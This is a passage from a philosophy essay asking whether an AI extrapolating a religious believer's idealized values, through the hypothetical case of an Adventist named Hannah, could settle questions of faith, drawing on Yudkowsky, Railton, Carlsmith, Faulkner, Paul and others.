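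Some procedures are still better than others. Adventists and atheists would presumably both exclude hypnosis, forged documents and lack of sleep. They could also agree that Hannah should hear the best case from each side. Enoch and Carlsmith are right that such choices express values, but people who disagree about God can share many of those values.

### When partial agreement is enough

The final step of the argument from circumstance infers that there is no answer at all because a person's possible selves would disagree to some extent. Yudkowsky's proposal is designed to avoid that conclusion. It allows for spread among the extrapolated wishes by having the AI act only where they agree strongly enough.

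Suppose an AI could run Hannah's reflection thousands of times. When she reads first, 90% of the runs end with her giving up the Sabbath and 95% with her wanting to forgive more. When the illness comes first, the figures are 30% and 97%. If half of the runs put the reading first, she gives up the Sabbath in 60% of all runs. If only a fifth of them do, that falls to 42% (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30). So whether most possible Hannahs would keep the Sabbath depends on how the programmers mix the two orders, and it isn't clear that any fact about Hannah could determine the right mix. Under either mix, she wants to forgive more in about 96% or 97% of the runs.

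On these invented numbers, the AI could safely conclude that Hannah values forgiveness, but it should not interfere with how she spends her Saturdays. Carlsmith similarly doubts that many of his possible selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or producing helium, so he can call those projects mistakes even if they disagree about much else.

But the programmers would have to be sure that the agreement didn't come from something they had built into every run, such as the same one-sided library. Partial agreement also doesn't help with the questions on which Hannah's possible selves disagree, such as whether her children should stay in the church. Her family is more likely to argue about that than about whether she values forgiveness.

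### The argument from truth

The defender's argument doesn't rely on how people reflect:

1. Claims such as "God commands people to give a tenth of their income" are true or false, whatever anyone believes.
2. A fully informed person would know which they are.
3. Some of a believer's values rest on such claims.
4. A fully informed person would not keep a value that rested on a claim they knew to be false.
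5. So if the claims are false, the believer's idealized values don't include the values that rest on them, however hard it would be to persuade the actual believer.

If this argument works, Railton can ignore the evidence about persuasion. The argument also applies to atheists. If God exists and commands the tithe, an atheist's idealized values can't rest on the claim that there is no such God.

The opening claim covers only part of religion, though few people would reject it. Cottingham argues in *Conversion, Self-discovery and Moral Change* that religious allegiance typically includes claims about God, but that its moral and practical side is more important for most believers. Correcting such a believer's doctrines might leave most of her religious life as it was.

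The claim about full information is true by definition, but anyone who uses the argument has to know what that information is. Axtell cites the philosopher Robert McKim, who thinks the evidence about God is abundant, varied and very hard to add up, partly because one group counts as evidence what another doesn't. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* (Faulkner 2019) describes a disagreement that extends to the methods themselves. Faulkner borrows the example of Abel, who believes on the Bible's authority that the Earth is 7,000 years old, and Cain, who relies on fossils and historical records. They share no further principle that would settle the matter, and Abel can defend the Bible's authority only by relying on it.

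Faulkner has no doubt that Abel is wrong about the Earth, and an AI could reasonably supply that fact. Supplying "there is no God" would be much harder to justify. A programmer who did so would be putting his own conclusion into Hannah's mind and then reporting what she would want if she agreed with him. An Adventist programmer could do the same with the opposite conclusion. There may well be a correct answer about Hannah's idealized values, but people who disagree about God will disagree about what it is.

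A list of facts might not be enough anyway. Firth excludes ethical facts from what his ideal observer knows. "God commands a tithe" is not an ethical claim, but "people ought to obey God" is. Two people who knew every non-ethical fact, including that God existed, could still disagree about whether to obey.

The argument also applies only to values that rest on the disputed claim, as Hannah's wish to tithe does. Care and fairness seem to depend very little on religion. The argument doesn't apply to her love of a quiet Saturday either, and it gives no reason to favor one of the two Hannahs who disagree about it, since both already know that there is no God.

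### A believer who puts faithfulness first

Hannah might also object to the whole procedure. She could say that she promised to be faithful, and that faithful people don't keep checking whether their promise was wise. She could add that what she would want after going through a procedure she rejects is not what she values. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that having faith in something involves being willing to act on it without first looking for more evidence. For example, a wife who has faith in her husband doesn't hire a detective to check on him. Buchak thinks this can sometimes be rational, such as when the evidence is already strong and delay would be harmful.

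Carlsmith raises a related worry about people who care little about the truth and would choose to stop inquiring. If a theorist gives such a person full information anyway, the theory ranks truth above something she values more. If the theorist respects her wish not to know, her idealized values may just be the values she already has.

The defender has a good reply in many cases. Hannah wants to be faithful to a God who exists. She can care whether he does without wanting to investigate, just as a wife can care very much whether her husband is faithful but refuse to hire a detective. Christianity itself often treats the truth of its claims as essential. The apostle Paul told the Corinthians that if Christ had not risen, their faith was worthless. If Hannah agrees with him, she already accepts that the facts could count against her religion.

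She may not agree, however. By now she may care about being someone who keeps her word and stays with her people, and her promise was partly to them. If so, full information about God would not remove that reason, and only part of her faithfulness would depend on the disputed claim.

### Whether later approval can decide

Asking Hannah afterwards whether she is glad she changed may not settle the matter, because both versions of her may say yes. The Hannah who kept the Sabbath thinks her mother's illness taught her what the church was for, while the Hannah who gave it up thinks that reading first kept her from being swayed by kindness.

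Real converts and deconverts often approve of their present view in the same way. Cottingham quotes the French philosopher André Comte-Sponville, who lost a strong Christian faith at about eighteen and felt that he had entered "the real world at long last". Cottingham thinks religious conversion typically feels like facing a moral demand that the person cannot refuse, whereas Comte-Sponville felt such demands fall away. Either change can seem like progress to the person who went through it, and Cottingham leaves open whether Comte-Sponville's sense of freedom was moral growth or a temptation.

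Faulkner explains why such approval carries so little weight. A convert usually sees the old outlook as a massive error and has a story about how the error arose and ended. The apostle Paul could say that sin had corrupted his earlier judgement, and a former believer can say that fear and childhood habit had corrupted hers. Both are judging the old outlook by the standards of the new one, so someone who still holds the old outlook has no reason to accept their explanations.

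Carlsmith's examples illustrate the same difficulty. If approving of a change afterwards were enough to validate it, a great many procedures would pass. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who read it would afterwards regard it as a revelation, but before reading it she may reasonably think it would only brainwash her. Similarly, someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make that person grateful for it.

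Consulting only people who have lived both with and without a religion doesn't help much. John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* that the better judges of two pleasures are people who know both. Adult converts and deconverts have all lived both ways, but the two groups recommend opposite changes. Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to whether someone thinks they were right to change. About half of the leavers in the Chinese study felt worse afterwards, and a person can miss the comfort of a belief while being sure it was false.

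A stricter test would be whether the new outlook can be justified by standards the person already had. Faulkner notes that a successful scientific theory can usually explain why the theory it replaced worked as well as it did, so the two share some standards. He thinks this is often not true when people move between religious or ethical outlooks. But many deconversions are probably less abrupt than his examples. The former Christians who thought hell unjust were applying ideas about fairness that they held while they still believed. Daniel, the Baptist deacon, already expected honest accounts of the same event to agree before he applied that standard to the Gospels.

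This test gives some support to changes of belief that begin from shared standards. It is less useful for choosing between the two Hannahs, because each can trace her view of the Sabbath to something she already cared about, one to her family and the other to honesty.

### Whether Hannah has to accept the answer

Even if all of Hannah's possible selves agreed, she could still ask why she should want what they want. Bernard Williams argued that people have a reason to do something only if they could reach the decision to do it by deliberating from what they already care about. Faulkner discusses Williams's example of Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character. Owen's family insists he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams thought if Owen couldn't reach the family's conclusion by deliberating, their claim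 was a bluff. John McDowell replied that Owen might still come to see the reason through a conversion.

Williams drew no sharp line between deliberation, inspiration and conversion, but Faulkner separates them. For Faulkner, a conversion in the full sense is a change that people don't choose, between outlooks that each make no sense from within the other. The person can't see or work out beforehand that the new judgement is true. Such a change has no ordinary rational justification, although someone in a crisis may reasonably take part in a new way of life in the hope that it will come to make sense, as Pascal advised doubters to go to mass. Faulkner compares this to going to sleep, because people can create the right conditions but then have to let it happen.

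On this view, Hannah-Plus's authority depends on her distance from Hannah. If Hannah could get from her own concerns to the advice by learning facts and thinking them through, she has reason to take it. But if she would first have to become someone whose concerns she can't now understand, Hannah-Plus is in much the same position as Owen's family. Yudkowsky's measure of distance and Railton's requirement that a person's good be able to engage them reflect a similar concern.

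L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience explains why a sensible person might refuse even to start. Such an experience teaches people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and changes what they care about, so they can't judge beforehand how much they will value the result. Her best-known examples are having a first child and becoming a vampire. Blanchard and Paul apply the idea to religion. Their sceptic is happy to read arguments for God, but he won't try opening himself to complete submission because he fears it would corrupt his thinking and turn him into someone alien to him. *The Paradox of Empathy* (Paul 2021) describes a general conflict between the duty to be open to new evidence and the risk of what Paul calls mental corruption.

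By the same reasoning, if the sceptic may refuse a year of prayer because of what it might do to him, Hannah may refuse a year among people who find prayer absurd. The year could change how each of them judges evidence, as well as give them new evidence, so neither is refusing only to look at evidence. However, this defence would let people protect almost any outlook from change, including people in abusive groups. Anyone who uses it should at least ask whether the change they fear would come from learning something or merely from pressure.

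Paul's argument is also more relevant to undergoing reflection than to taking advice from someone who has undergone it. Hannah-Plus gives advice without asking Hannah to become like her. Hannah can reject the experience of losing her faith and still have reason to listen, just as someone who never wants to study medicine can have reason to follow a doctor's advice. But Hannah has no way to check advice about what to care for that compares to a patient checking a doctor's advice by seeing whether they recover.

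In a 1996 article, Rosati argued that what a person would want under ideal conditions bears on her good only if she would care about that fact under good but ordinary conditions, when she is awake, calm and not overlooking information she could easily get. This ties the ideal to the actual person's judgement. It could also mean that, of two people with the same idealized values, those values have authority over only one, because only she cares what she would want if she knew more.

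Carlsmith goes further and treats his idealized selves as advisers whom he can choose to follow or ignore. He would trust them while he could still understand how they had learned more than he knows, and less as they became stranger. This seems to fit Hannah's case better than treating either version of her as the final judge. If both tell her that no God wants the tithe, and she has reason to believe them, she should listen, because she tithes to obey him. When they disagree about the Sabbath, she can learn from each what she might come to miss or resent, and still light the candles on Friday evening.
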